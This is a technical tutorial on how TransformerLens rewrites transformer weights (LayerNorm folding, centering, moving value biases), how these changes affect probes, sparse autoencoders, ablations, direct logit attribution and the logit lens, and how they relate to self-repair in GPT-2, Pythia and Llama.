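If a head's attention weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and its values are the single numbers 1, 4 and 10, the weighted average of the values is 2.8. Adding a bias of 2 to each value before averaging raises the result to 4.8. The bias would add exactly 2 with any other attention pattern too.

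The head's output matrix `W_O` then turns the bias into a fixed vector, `b_V W_O`, which the head writes at every position whatever the prompt. Because the layer adds up its heads' outputs, the fixed vectors of all twelve heads simply add to the layer's own output bias:

`b_O_new = b_O + sum over heads of b_V W_O`

The library stores this sum and sets the value biases to zero, which is 768 numbers per layer in GPT-2 small. The zeroed biases include whatever the folding step added to them, so part of the first LayerNorm's bias ends up in the attention layer's output bias.

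Some models save memory by sharing one value vector among several heads. Each of these heads writes its own copy of the shared bias, so the 2.x code repeats the bias once per head before multiplying it by that head's output matrix.

This step depends on attention weights that sum to one, and a student's intervention can break that condition. Zeroing the 0.6 for " Tower" in `hook_pattern`, as in the earlier example, leaves weights that sum to 0.4. In the original model, the head then writes only 0.4 of its fixed vector. In the processed model, the layer's output bias still adds the whole vector. The same edit therefore has different effects in the two models, even though their unedited predictions agree. Setting the attention score to minus infinity instead avoids this discrepancy because the remaining weights still sum to one.

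OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models also break the condition by design. They have an additional learned term in the denominator of the attention softmax, so a head's attention weights add up to less than one. The documentation of the 3.x folding function justifies folding on the grounds that these weights add up to one, and it mentions no check for models where they don't.

### The optional rewriting of head matrices

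An attention head's effect depends on two products of its matrices. `W_Q W_K^T` (the query matrix times the transpose of the key matrix) determines the attention scores, apart from biases. `W_V W_O` determines what the head writes for each position it attends to. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, because multiplying `W_V` by any invertible matrix and `W_O` by its inverse leaves their product unchanged.

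The option `refactor_factored_attn_matrices` picks one particular pair using the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as `U S V^T`. The columns of `U` and `V` are perpendicular unit vectors, and `S` contains stretching factors. The library sets the new value matrix to `U S` and the new output matrix to `V^T`.

Suppose a head has one internal number in a model of width 2. Its value matrix is the column `(3, 4)` and its output matrix is the row `(0, 2)`. An input of `(1, 1)` gives an internal value of 7, and the head writes `(0, 14)`. After the rewrite, the column is `(6, 8)` and the row is `(0, 1)`. The internal value is now 14, but the head still writes `(0, 14)`. The value matrix now does all the scaling and the output row has length 1, so the size of `hook_z` at a position equals the size of what the head writes there.

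For queries and keys, the library gives each matrix the square roots of the stretching factors, because there is no reason to assign the factors entirely to one matrix. To handle the biases, the code adds an entry that is always 1 to the input and treats the query and key biases as the weights for that entry. It then decomposes the enlarged matrices and separates the biases out again.

The documentation of both releases describes the method as experimental and says only that the new matrices are hopefully easier to interpret. The 2.x code includes a check that blocks the method on models with rotary position embeddings, including Llama. After applying `W_Q` and `W_K`, these models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The product that determines a score then changes with the distance between the two tokens, so no single decomposition works for every distance.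 The rotation doesn't affect values or outputs, so the second half of the method would still be valid, but the check blocks the whole function.

### The division that remains

After folding, a LayerNorm still subtracts the mean and divides the result by its size. Because the subtraction is linear, the library can build it into the weights that write to the residual stream by centering them. The LayerNorm's own subtraction then has no effect in an unedited run. No choice of weights can replace the division, which is not linear.

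Doubling `x` in the worked example shows this. The centered vector becomes `(-4, -2, 0, 6)`, its product with the folded column is 6, and its size is 3.742, so the output is again 0.604. A linear map would have doubled the 1.604 that the vector contributed before the bias was added.

Because of the division, a component can also change an output by adding a vector whose dot product with that output's folded column is zero. Suppose an earlier layer adds `(0, 2, -3, 1)` to `x`. The dot product of this vector with the folded column `(2, -1, 0, 2)` is zero, so the numerator stays at 3. But the residual vector is now `(1, 4, 0, 7)`, and its centered version has a size of 2.739, so the output drops from 0.604 to 3/2.739 - 1 = 0.095.

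Some components of GPT-2 act through its final LayerNorm. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes "entropy neurons", MLP units that write in directions the unembedding maps to almost nothing. These neurons change the size of the residual vector, so the final LayerNorm divides by a different number. This moves all the logits closer together or further apart, which changes the model's confidence but not the ranking of the possible next tokens. A student who thought that folding had removed LayerNorm would project these neurons' outputs through the unembedding, see almost no effect, and wrongly conclude that the neurons do almost nothing.

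The same work compared GPT-2 Small with a version that has no LayerNorm. Removing LayerNorm's division changes the function the model computes, so it requires further training, whereas folding requires none. The researchers expected attribution patching, a linear approximation to activation patching, to be more accurate in the model without LayerNorm. They found no improvement on prompts like the one about John and Mary, and concluded that other non-linear parts, such as the attention softmax and the MLPs, must be the main obstacle. The division therefore matters a great deal for entropy neurons but, on the evidence of this one task, not much for the accuracy of attribution patching.

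### Models for which a step fails

Each derivation relies on a feature of GPT-2 that another model may lack. HookedTransformer checks for several such cases. The table describes its behaviour, based on the 2.x source and TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), which covers 3.x.

| Feature of the model | Steps affected | What HookedTransformer does |
|---|---|---|
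| RMSNorm (Llama, Mistral) | Centering of reading and writing weights | 2.x folds the scale and skips both centerings |
| Capped logits (Gemma 2) | Centering the unembedding | 3.x turns it off with a warning |
| Normalisation after each layer (OLMo 2) | Folding, centering the writing weights | 3.x turns both off with a warning |
| Mixture of experts (Mixtral) | Folding | 2.x and 3.x skip it with a warning |
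| Rotary positions (Llama) | Rewriting the head matrices | 2.x stops with an error |
| Positions added only to queries and keys (Shortformer) | Folding, centering the writing weights, centering the unembedding | 3.x turns all three off with warnings |

RMSNorm is the most important case because so many current models use it. It divides `(1, 2, 3, 6)` by its root mean square, 3.536, without subtracting the mean. With the column `(2, -1, 0, 2)`, the result is 12/3.536 = 3.394. If the library had centered the vector first, the result would have been 3/1.871 = 1.604. These models can use the direction `(1, 1, ..., 1)` like any other, so removing it damages them. Folding the scale is still exact because it doesn't depend on the mean.

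The documentation of compatibility mode doesn't mention this limit. It lists `center_writing_weights` as on by default. It recommends the mode for studying the size of the residual stream because centering gives the stream "a meaningful zero", but that reason doesn't apply to Llama. The 3.x documentation of the folding function includes the RMSNorm exception, but the description of the writing-weight step doesn't. A student who enables the mode on an RMSNorm model should compare its probabilities with those of an unprocessed copy.

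Centering the writing weights is invalid if even one component reads the residual stream without first removing its mean. A few small models that Nanda trained use LayerNorm everywhere except just before the unembedding, where they use RMSNorm. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/config/HookedTransformerConfig.py* attributes this to "a dumb bug" in his code. The library therefore leaves all of these models' writing weights uncentered. However, the 2.x folding code still appears to subtract the mean from each column of their unembedding, which would not be exact after an RMSNorm, so it is also worth comparing these models' predictions with and without folding.

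Gemma 2, from Google, limits its logits by replacing each logit `l` with `cap * tanh(l / cap)`. This function is nearly straight around zero and flattens out towards the cap, so subtracting the same constant from every logit before the cap can change the model's probabilities. With a cap of 4, chosen small to make the effect visible, the logits `(5, 3, 1)` give the first token a probability of 0.66. Subtracting 3 from each gives `(2, 0, -2)` and raises that probability to 0.85. The page on compatibility mode lists no exception for this case either.

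According to Google's *Gemma explained*, Gemma 3 replaces soft-capping with QK-norm, which normalises the queries and keys. QK-norm's learned scale is hard to fold because a normalised query is rotated and then enters a dot product with a key, so no weight matrix follows that could absorb the scale. The ordinary normalisation before the attention layer can still fold into `W_Q` and `W_K`, because those matrices follow it directly. The 2.x code folds the normalisation steps before attention, before the MLP and before the unembedding, and an additional one inside the MLP of models that use the SoLU activation function. It doesn't fold QK-norm.

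OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalises each layer's output just before adding it to the residual stream. The learned scale can't be folded forward, because the next operation is an addition, which has no weights to absorb it. It can't be folded back into the layer's output matrix either, because rescaling the matrix's entries would change the number that the normalisation divides by. The layers also read the stream without normalising it, so removing the stream's mean would change their outputs.

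Some failures come from the way a model stores its scale. Gemma's normalisation multiplies by one plus the stored number, according to Forgather's *Gemma-3 (text)*, the notes to a model-conversion project, so a stored zero leaves an entry unchanged. A program that folded the stored number directly into the next matrix would multiply the corresponding row by zero, erasing it. In TransformerLens 3.x, each architecture's adapter can correct weights before the standard processing begins. The example in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/architecture_adapter.py* is a different feature of Gemma, which multiplies its embeddings by the square root of the model's width.

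The library skips some rewrites that are mathematically possible. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP with several alternatives and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. The library warns that the normalisation weights "can't be folded" in such a model. In Mixtral, however, the router and the experts all begin with a linear map, so a more elaborate program could fold the scale into each of them. The library also doesn't center the unembedding for Shortformer models, although the softmax argument doesn't depend on positions. Because these warnings describe the software's limits, a student needs to check the derivation to learn whether a rewrite is valid for a particular model.

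Rounding can still change the predictions, because a computer stores each folded weight at limited precision. Both releases advise against processing for models loaded in reduced precision. Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive, because a tiny error can change which expert the router selects. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that Mixtral's half-precision logits differed from the original model's with a standard deviation of about 0.002, and suggests skipping the processing as one remedy. The test doesn't isolate the effect of processing, though, since HookedTransformer is a reimplementation and would have rounding differences of its own.

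### What the derivations can teach

Students gain most from the arguments behind these steps. Those who follow them learn that GPT-2 can't use one direction of its residual stream, that only differences between logits affect its predictions, and that a value bias adds the same vector to a head's output wherever the head attends. They couldn't see this in a list of weights or hook names.

When HookedTransformer loads GPT-2, it makes all four changes but prints only a line reporting that the model has loaded. It prints warnings about processing when it skips a step or loads a model in reduced precision, but neither happens with GPT-2 by default. A student who begins with GPT-2 may therefore first learn of centering when they load a Llama model and see a message that the library couldn't do it. TransformerBridge makes the processing more visible, if only because the student has to request it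 and can see a switch for each step.

In *Formulation*, notes for a class on interpretability, Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) tell students that they can "lightly ignore the layer norm when building intuition", because its weights fold into the following linear layer. The advice is reasonable for a first sketch of the model, and they limit it to intuition. But folding handles only the scale and bias, and the notes don't mention the division. A student could conclude that LayerNorm is linear and then get the doubling example wrong.

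A short exercise would expose the misunderstanding. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.granular_weight_processing module* describes tests that try each processing step separately and in combination to find which one causes a problem. A student can do the same with GPT-2 in full precision by predicting what each switch will do to the logits and the probabilities, then loading the model with only that switch on and comparing the results.

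Students can also be asked why compatibility mode is "one-shot". TransformerLens advises against calling it twice because the second call repeats the centering subtractions. In exact arithmetic, though, a second centering subtracts zero. A second folding would corrupt the weights if the normalisation layer still held its old scale, since the column `(2, -1, 0, 2)` would become `(4, -1, 0, 1)`. The process also can't be reversed, because many combinations of scale and original column give `(2, -1, 0, 2)` and the folded model doesn't record which one it came from.

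A harder test is to find a redundancy that the library leaves in place. GPT-2's key biases are an example. A head adds the same bias `b_K` to every key, so the score for position `j` is

`q · (k_j + b_K) / 8 = q · k_j / 8 + q · b_K / 8`

The last term doesn't depend on `j`, so it adds the same amount to every score for that query. The softmax cancels it, just as it cancels a constant added to all the logits. Setting all 9,216 key biases in GPT-2 small to zero would leave every prediction unchanged. This argument would fail for Llama-style models, because the rotation would make a key bias depend on its position. A student who can work this out has learned something from weight processing that using the processed model alone would not teach.

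## What does weight processing change inside the model?

Suppose a student loads GPT-2 small twice, with and without the default processing, and runs both copies on the Eiffel Tower prompt. Both give " Paris" the same probability up to rounding, but many values in their activation caches differ.

### What stays the same and what moves

The table follows from the derivations for GPT-2. It describes HookedTransformer when the user doesn't edit anything during the run.

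| Value | After default processing | Step responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, loss, differences between logits | Same | |
| Queries, keys, attention scores and pattern | Same | |
| MLP values before and after GELU | Same | |
| The number LayerNorm divides by | Same | |
| Logits | All shift equally at each position | Centering the unembedding |
| Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | Lose their mean | Centering the writing weights |
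| Each head's values and their average (`hook_z`) | Lose a fixed vector | Moving the value biases |
| Normalised copy (`hook_normalized`) | Lacks the learned scale and bias | Folding |

In the width-4 example from the last section, the unprocessed LayerNorm outputs `(-2.138, 0.465, 0, 0.802)`. The folded version, which a comment in the TransformerLens source describes as just the "center and normalise" part, outputs `(-1.069, -0.535, 0, 1.604)`. The second entry changes sign, and the entry with the largest magnitude is the last instead of the first. A student who ranks the dimensions of `hook_normalized` by magnitude will get a different ranking from each copy of the model.

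Removing the mean also changes the lengths of residual vectors and the angles between them. The vector `(1, 2, 3, 6)` has length 7.07, and its centered version has length 3.74. Its cosine similarity with `(6, 3, 2, 1)` is 0.48 before both vectors are centered and -0.86 after. GPT-2's layers use only the centered vectors, so the second similarity better describes the difference that can affect their output.

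The effect is this large only when a vector has a large mean. Centering removes a share of the vector's squared length equal to the squared cosine of its angle with the direction `(1, 1, ..., 1)`. That share is a quarter at 60 degrees, less than one percent at 85, and zero at 90. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) measured this angle for residual vectors from a million tokens of Wikipedia text. In four of the five LayerNorm models tested, it averaged 90 degrees with very little spread.

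The exception was GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. The study didn't include GPT-2 small, so students who use that model can't assume that centering makes little difference. The two Llama models in the study, which use RMSNorm, also averaged 90 degrees. If a program centered a Llama model's weights by mistake, the error might therefore be small enough to go unnoticed.

Weight processing also hides that GPT-2 uses one table for both its embedding and unembedding. A student who compares the processed `W_E` and `W_U` will find different numbers and could wrongly conclude that GPT-2 learned separate vectors for reading a token and predicting it.

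The original weights can be misleading too. HookedTransformer's `tokens_to_residual_directions` function returns a token's column of `W_U` as the direction in the residual stream that raises its logit. The TransformerLens source documentation warns that without folding the results "will be misleading", because the final LayerNorm's scale also affects the logit. If the width-4 example's column, `(1, -1, 0, 4)`, belonged to an unembedding, its last entry would look by far the most important. After folding, the column is `(1.25, -1.75, -0.75, 1.25)`, and the second entry is the largest in magnitude.

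### Probes, steering vectors and autoencoders

Researchers often fit a tool to one set of activations and use it on others. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from a model's activations. A linear probe takes the dot product of a residual vector `x` with learned weights `p` and compares the result with a threshold. If a student fits the probe on the original model and uses it on the processed one, its score becomes

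`p · (x - mean(x)) = p · x - mean(x) * sum(p)`

With `p = (1, 0, 0, 0.5)` and `x = (1, 2, 3, 6)`, the probe's score falls from 4 to -0.5. If the threshold is zero, the probe gives the opposite answer, although both models make the same next-token prediction.

A student can easily use a probe fitted on the processed model with the original model by first subtracting each vector's mean. Using a probe fitted on the original model with the processed one is harder, because the processed vectors no longer contain the mean and the student would have to run the original model to get it back. A probe fitted on the original activations may also use information that GPT-2 can't. If the mean of `x` happened to track the property of interest, the probe could succeed by reading a direction that every later LayerNorm removes.

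A steering vector, which a researcher adds to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour, is less sensitive to processing. The next LayerNorm subtracts the mean in either version of GPT-2, so adding the same vector has the same effect on the predictions. The effects can differ if the researcher rescales the vector first. For example, `(3, 1, 1, 3)` has length 4.47, but its centered version, `(1, -1, -1, 1)`, has length 2. If a student extracts the vector from each model and scales both to length 1, the one from the processed model will be more than twice as strong.

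Processing can cause more trouble for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose features switch on only when a score passes a threshold. Removing the mean from the activations shifts each feature's score by a different amount, so some features may switch on or off. The *Usage Guide* for SAELens, a library for training and using SAEs, warns that the default processing in `from_pretrained` "may break your SAE". It recommends `from_pretrained_no_processing` because most SAEs are trained on a model's raw activations. An SAE trained on a processed model needs the processed activations.

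Even if a feature's score barely moves, the usual measure of reconstruction error can change. Suppose an autoencoder trained on the original GPT-2 receives `(-2, -1, 0, 3)` from the processed model and still reconstructs `(1, 2, 3, 6)`. The mean squared error is 9, which would normally suggest a poor reconstruction, even though replacing one vector with the other wouldn't affect GPT-2's predictions because the next LayerNorm treats them identically.

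The same developers give narrower advice for training in SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, where they say it is often best to set `center_writing_weights` to `False` when loading the model. For an autoencoder on the residual stream, this is enough to keep the original activations, because the other default steps don't change that stream. An autoencoder on `hook_z` would also need `fold_value_biases=False`. One on the MLP's values after GELU should work with or without weight processing, which doesn't change those values.

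The example that accompanies the warning uses Gemma 2, an RMSNorm model. HookedTransformer 2.x doesn't center the weights that write to the residual stream in such models, so its default processing should leave that stream unchanged apart from rounding. The warning matters most for LayerNorm models such as GPT-2 and Pythia. Still, autoencoder users lose nothing by following it for Gemma 2, and they don't have to work out which processing steps apply.

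A student who downloads an autoencoder should find out whether its makers loaded the model with weight processing. The model and hook names aren't enough to tell, because "GPT-2 small, `blocks.2.hook_resid_pre`" can refer to either version. SAELens stores the training settings in `cfg.json`, next to the weights.

### When the same edit has different effects

Removing a head can give different results in the original and processed models. The earlier function `remove_head` set one head's `hook_z` to zero. In the original model, `hook_z` includes the head's value bias, so this edit removes the bias too. In the processed model, the bias is part of the attention layer's output bias, which the edit doesn't change.

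In the last section's example, a head had a weighted average of 2.8 and a value bias of 2. Setting its output to zero removes everything the head writes in the original model, which is 4.8, but only the 2.8 that depends on the prompt in the processed model. A student who repeats the ablation of head 8 on both copies of GPT-2 should therefore expect different losses, although the losses before the ablation agree.

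Replacing `hook_z` with its average over many prompts avoids the discrepancy. The average includes the bias in the original model and excludes it in the processed one, so the edited layer writes the same vector in both, apart from the mean of the vector's entries. This works only if the average comes from the version of the model being run. If a student puts values from the original model into the processed one, the layer adds the bias twice.

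### Half precision and Mixtral

The rounding error in each rewritten weight depends on the number format. With 32-bit numbers, rounding changes a weight by at most about 0.000006 percent. With float16, a common half-precision format, the limit is about 0.05 percent.

Such errors usually stay small unless they change a router's choice of expert, as they can in Mixtral. Its router scores eight experts for each token and uses the two with the highest scores. Suppose the top three scores are 2.1, 1.5004 and 1.5001. An error of 0.0005 can put the third expert ahead of the second, replacing the expert that supplies about 35 percent of the layer's output.

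The TransformerLens documentation reports a standard deviation of 0.002 for logit errors in Mixtral at half precision. An error of that size in one logit changes the odds between two tokens by only 0.2 percent. But the standard deviation can be small when most errors are tiny and a few are large, and occasional switches between experts would produce that pattern. The documentation doesn't give the largest error.

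Besides higher precision, another suggestion from TransformerLens is to skip weight processing. That may not help with Mixtral in HookedTransformer 2.x, which already skips normalization folding and centering the writing weights for this model. Mixtral also has no value biases to move. The only remaining step is centering the unembedding, which comes after the last router and so can't affect the choice of expert. Any switches between experts probably happen because HookedTransformer does the arithmetic in a different order from the Hugging Face code. Moving to TransformerBridge should help because it runs the Hugging Face code itself.

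### How the default changed in version 3.0

HookedTransformer has long offered a way to load the original weights. Version 3.0 changed which weights a student gets from the standard loading line:

```python
# 2.x, and still available in 3.x: processed weights
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")

# 3.x: original weights
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("gpt2")

# 3.x: processed weights again
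model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("gpt2")
model.enable_compatibility_mode()
```

According to the TransformerLens migration guide, the biggest behavioural change is that the processing switches, including `fold_ln` and `center_unembed`, have moved from the loading call to `enable_compatibility_mode()`. By default, the bridge's logits and activations therefore match Hugging Face's rather than HookedTransformer's, according to the README.

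This line from an older notebook gives different results after the change:

```python
cache["blocks.0.hook_resid_post"].mean(dim=-1)
```

The line returns the mean of the residual vector at each token. Every mean is zero, up to rounding, when GPT-2 is loaded the first or third way, while the second way gives whatever means the original weights produce. The line runs without an error in all three cases, but the difference also affects any later line that uses vector lengths or cosine similarities.

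The line is therefore a quick test of which version of GPT-2 a notebook has loaded. A second test is the mean of the logits, `logits.mean(dim=-1)`, which is zero only if the library has centered the unembedding. The first test doesn't work for Llama, whose residual stream keeps its mean even when HookedTransformer loads the model with the default settings.

### Automatic processing or a visible step

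*Further comments*, the explanatory notes that accompany the 2.x code, gives the developers' original case for automatic processing. The notes argue that it never makes sense to treat a LayerNorm's scale and the following matrix as separate objects. They also describe the common mistake of multiplying the residual stream by an MLP's input matrix and forgetting the LayerNorm in between. This shortcut gives a better approximation with folded weights, so automatic folding helps beginners who don't yet know that the scale exists.

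The code documentation from TransformerLens makes only a modest claim for centering the unembedding, that it leaves the logits "(slightly) more interpretable".

The case for centering the writing weights is much weaker. "Why is removing this dimension useful? I have no idea!" *further comments* says. Centering stops a probe from using a direction that GPT-2 ignores, and it makes cosine similarities reflect what the layers can read. But a student can get both benefits by subtracting the mean from the cached vectors. Centering is also the step that changes the residual stream, where many researchers fit their autoencoders.

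Original weights make it easier to compare results across tools. A residual vector from the bridge's new default mode should match one from nnsight or Hugging Face's own code, so a probe fitted with one library should work with another. Students can also check values against the published model without first undoing the processing. However, an unprocessed `W_U` omits the final LayerNorm's scale, which can confuse students.

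The separate switches make a compromise possible:

```python
model.enable_compatibility_mode(center_writing_weights=False)
```

For GPT-2, this gives the student a folded unembedding and keeps the original residual stream, so autoencoders trained on that stream still work. The student also has to decide about each step, which the old default did not require. Making these steps visible is better for teaching if the course explains them. A student who copies `enable_compatibility_mode()` from a migration guide without knowing what it does is no better off than one who used HookedTransformer.

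## When does summing the residual stream explain a prediction?

Once the final LayerNorm's scale is part of the unembedding, each vocabulary token has one column of 768 numbers. A student can take the dot product of that column with any component's output to see how much the component adds to the token's logit. This method, called direct logit attribution, is exact for a recorded run. But the amount it assigns to a component can differ greatly from the effect of removing that component.

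### Splitting a logit into credits

GPT-2 small's final residual vector `r` at the last token of the Eiffel Tower prompt is a sum of 26 outputs, counting the token row and the position row. With TransformerLens's default processing, the logit for " Paris" is

`logit = (r · u) / s + b`

where `u` is the " Paris" column of the folded unembedding, `s` is the root mean square of `r`, and `b` is the token's entry in the unembedding bias. The dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

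`logit = (c1 · u) / s + (c2 · u) / s + ... + (c26 · u) / s + b`

where `c1` to `c26` are the component outputs. Each term is one component's credit. All 26 share the same `s`, which depends on the whole vector.

Suppose a model has only two components, A and B, whose dot products with the column are 3 and 1. If the scale is 2 and there is no bias, the logit is (3 + 1)/2 = 2. A gets 1.5 of the credit and B gets 0.5.

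A student can split each layer's output further. An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs and a bias, and an MLP's output is the sum of its 3,072 neurons' contributions and a bias. `get_full_resid_decomposition` in TransformerLens returns all of these, with the biases summed into a single entry. For GPT-2 small that makes 37,011 vectors: 144 from heads, 36,864 from neurons, two from the token and position embeddings, and one for the summed biases.

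Weight processing can change how much credit some components get for a prediction without changing the total. For example, moving a head's value bias into the attention layer's output bias also moves the credit for that bias from the head to the output bias.

### How TransformerLens reuses the scale

For the usual split into 26 parts, a student needs two functions:

```python
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
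logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(prompt, prepend_bos=False)

parts, labels = cache.decompose_resid(return_labels=True)
credits = cache.logit_attrs(parts, " Paris")[:, 0, -1]
```

`decompose_resid` returns the component outputs at every position. `logit_attrs` divides them by the final LayerNorm's scale, which it looks up in the activation cache, and takes the dot products. The last line keeps only the final position. `logit_attrs` doesn't add `b`, so the 26 credits sum to the logit minus the token's bias. A student who forgets this will find a gap between the sum and the logit, and may go looking for a missing component.

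LayerNorm's scale applies to the whole residual stream at a position, which is the reason TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.ActivationCache* gives for reusing the stored value. Applying a new LayerNorm to each component would rescale them all to the same size. A component that wrote almost nothing would then look as large as one that wrote a long vector, and the components' contributions would no longer sum to the total.

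The example in the documentation prints the wrong component. It runs the small model tiny-stories-1M on "Why did the chicken cross the" and looks for the attention layer that contributes most to " road". `logit_attrs` returns 70 numbers, for ten components at seven positions. The code then calls `torch.argmax` without specifying a dimension, so it searches all 70 numbers, and uses the result as an index into the list of ten labels. The result is 5, so the code prints the label at that index, `3_attn_out`. But index 5 of the 70 numbers is the token embedding's credit at " cross", where the model is predicting the word after " cross". The TransformerLens source of June 2026 still has this example. Selecting the final position before searching, as in the code above, avoids the mistake.

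It is less clear how far these functions work with TransformerBridge. According to a comment in the same source, bridge users need only the stored values, but the description of `compute_head_results` lists both model classes as supported. A student can test the functions by checking that the credits plus `b` equal the logit, which also catches unfolded weights.

Credits also depend on which tokens the student compares. If a head adds 2 to the logit of every city, its credit is 2 for " Paris" but zero for the difference between " Paris" and " London". `logit_attrs` accepts an `incorrect_tokens` argument for such comparisons, though choosing the tokens is "both important and difficult", according to TransformerLens.

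### Stopping the sum early

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the remaining blocks had added nothing. In TransformerLens, `accumulated_resid(apply_ln=True)` returns the partial sums, already normalised, and the student multiplies them by `W_U`.

In the documentation's example with tiny-stories-1M, " road" starts at rank 4,442 among the possible next tokens, counting from zero. It rises to 78 by the input to block 6, drops to 387 at the input to block 7, and ends at 6. The documentation describes this kind of analysis as showing what the model "believes" at each point, but the ranks alone can't establish that the model nearly found the answer, lost confidence in it and then recovered. They would look the same if block 6 had written something useful that only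 block 7 could turn into a prediction.

TransformerLens has changed how it scales the partial sums. The documentation from before version 3.0 describes dividing every layer's vector by the stored scale. In the June 2026 source, `accumulated_resid` recalculates the scale for each vector when the stack runs to the end of the model. If the stack ends earlier, say at block 6, `apply_ln=True` uses the stored scale of block 6's first LayerNorm, so the result isn't a logit lens.

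Suppose B is the last component in the two-part example, and the vector before B has a size of 1.6. With the stored scale, the lens gives a logit of 3/2 = 1.5 before B and 2 after it, a rise equal to B's credit. With the recalculated scale, it gives 3/1.6 = 1.875 before B, so the rise is only 0.125. In the newer version, a student therefore can't get the credits by subtracting neighbouring rows of a logit lens plot.

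The documentation's example leaves out the unembedding bias, so its ranks are the same in both versions. Changing the positive number that divides all of a layer's logits doesn't reorder them, but it does change the probabilities. Suppose two tokens' logits differ by 4 before the division in an early layer whose vector has size 2. Dividing by the vector's own scale gives odds of 7.4 to 1 between them, while dividing by a final scale of 20 gives 1.2 to 1. The old method, which uses the final scale, makes early layers look much less certain because residual vectors tend to grow as they pass through a model. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) cites earlier work by Heimersheim and Turner that found this growth to be exponential.

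The lens often produces readable results. The blog post *decoding intermediate activations in llama 2 7b* describes interpretable outputs at most layers of that model, except for a few early ones. The unreadable layers may still hold information in a form that the unembedding can't decode.

A later method, the tuned lens, deals with this by learning a separate linear translation for each layer. The Tuned Lens tutorial loads GPT-2 into TransformerLens with `fold_ln=False`, because the lens applies the final LayerNorm itself. Direct logit attribution needs `fold_ln=True`, so a student can't safely use one loaded model for both.

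### Why removing a component gives a different number

In the two-part example, attribution gives B a credit of 0.5. Suppose the student removes B. The dot product falls from 4 to 3, but the vector also gets shorter, so its scale falls from 2 to 1.6. The logit therefore falls from 2 to 3/1.6 = 1.875, a loss of 0.125, which is a quarter of B's credit.

Removing B took away its own contribution, but it also made the final LayerNorm divide A's contribution by a smaller number. A's share rose from 1.5 to 1.875, which made up for most of what B had supplied. In general, when nothing else changes,

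`credit - real loss = (credit of everything else) * (old scale / new scale - 1)`

Here that is 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375.

The effect of removing B depends on how its vector relates to the rest. If B had pointed in the same direction as everything else, removing it would have lowered the scale to 1.5 and left the logit at 2, because LayerNorm discards the vector's length. If the scale had fallen below 1.5, the logit would have risen. If B had been cancelling part of A's vector, removing it could have raised the scale to 2.4 and cut the logit to 1.25, a larger loss than B's credit.

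The numbers change again when we compare two tokens. Suppose another token's logit is 1, all of it from A. Removing B raises that logit to 1.25, so the gap between the tokens falls from 1 to 0.625. This drop of 0.375 is closer to B's credit of 0.5 than the drop in the first token's logit was.

Students can easily miss this effect if they learn that everything about the residual stream is linear. Nanda writes in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that many layers read from and write to the stream and that "each operation is purely linear". The additions are linear, but LayerNorm's division is not.

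According to the explanatory notes for TransformerLens 2.x, students can mostly treat the scale used in the division as a constant, unless the circuit they are studying makes up a good fraction of the residual vector's length. This seems too optimistic for single heads because, under the formula, halving a small component's output roughly halves both its credit and the error, so the percentage error stays about the same. If the other components contribute 10 logits, a scale ratio of only 1.02 produces an error of 0.2, which is large for a head with a credit of 0.5.

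In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni and colleagues measured this error for every attention head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They subtracted each head's output from the final residual vector, recalculated the scale, and compared the resulting change in the correct next token's logit with the head's credit. The average discrepancy was 49 percent of the average size of the real change, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 30 to 66 percent. Only the scale could cause this discrepancy, because the outputs of all other components stayed fixed.

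The figure is a ratio of two averages, so it doesn't mean that each head's credit is wrong by about half. It may also overstate the problem for someone comparing tokens. The paper's formulas use the unembedding without centering it, and if the experiment did the same, part of the discrepancy could be an equal shift in every logit, which leaves the differences between them unchanged.

### When later components respond

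Another simplification, besides freezing the scale, is treating the outputs of later components as fixed. If a student removes a component from an early layer, every later component receives a different input and may write something else. Work such as *The Hydra Effect* had already reported self-repair, in which later components compensate for the removed one, mostly after removing whole layers. Rushing and Nanda looked for it in single heads on ordinary text, using models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families.

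They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text, which is called resample ablation. They then defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's own credit. In the two-part example, this is -0.125 - (-0.5) = 0.375. Across a million tokens of The Pile, a large collection of text, they found that for many heads in Pythia-1B, removing the head lowered the logit by less than its credit on average. The effect varied widely between tokens. Removing the same head could lower the logit by almost its full credit on one token and raise the logit on another.

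Part of the repair came from the final LayerNorm. Rushing and Nanda examined a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where the MLP doesn't read the attention layer's output, so no later component could respond to the ablation. On the 2 percent of tokens where the head's credit was highest, the LayerNorm scale fell in 91 percent of cases under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation, and all cases under zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes increased the correct logit even though the head's credit was positive.

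The widely quoted figure that LayerNorm accounts for about 30 percent of self-repair is a share of the head's original credit, though Rushing and Nanda's paper describes it in several ways. The calculation divides the repair due to LayerNorm by that credit, limits each ratio to between 0 and 100 percent, and averages over the tokens with the highest credit. If a head has a credit of 1, removing it causes a loss of only 0.4, and LayerNorm supplies 0.3 of the 0.6 repair, then LayerNorm has repaired 30 percent of the credit but accounts for half the self-repair. Rushing and Nanda advise treating the number as directional.

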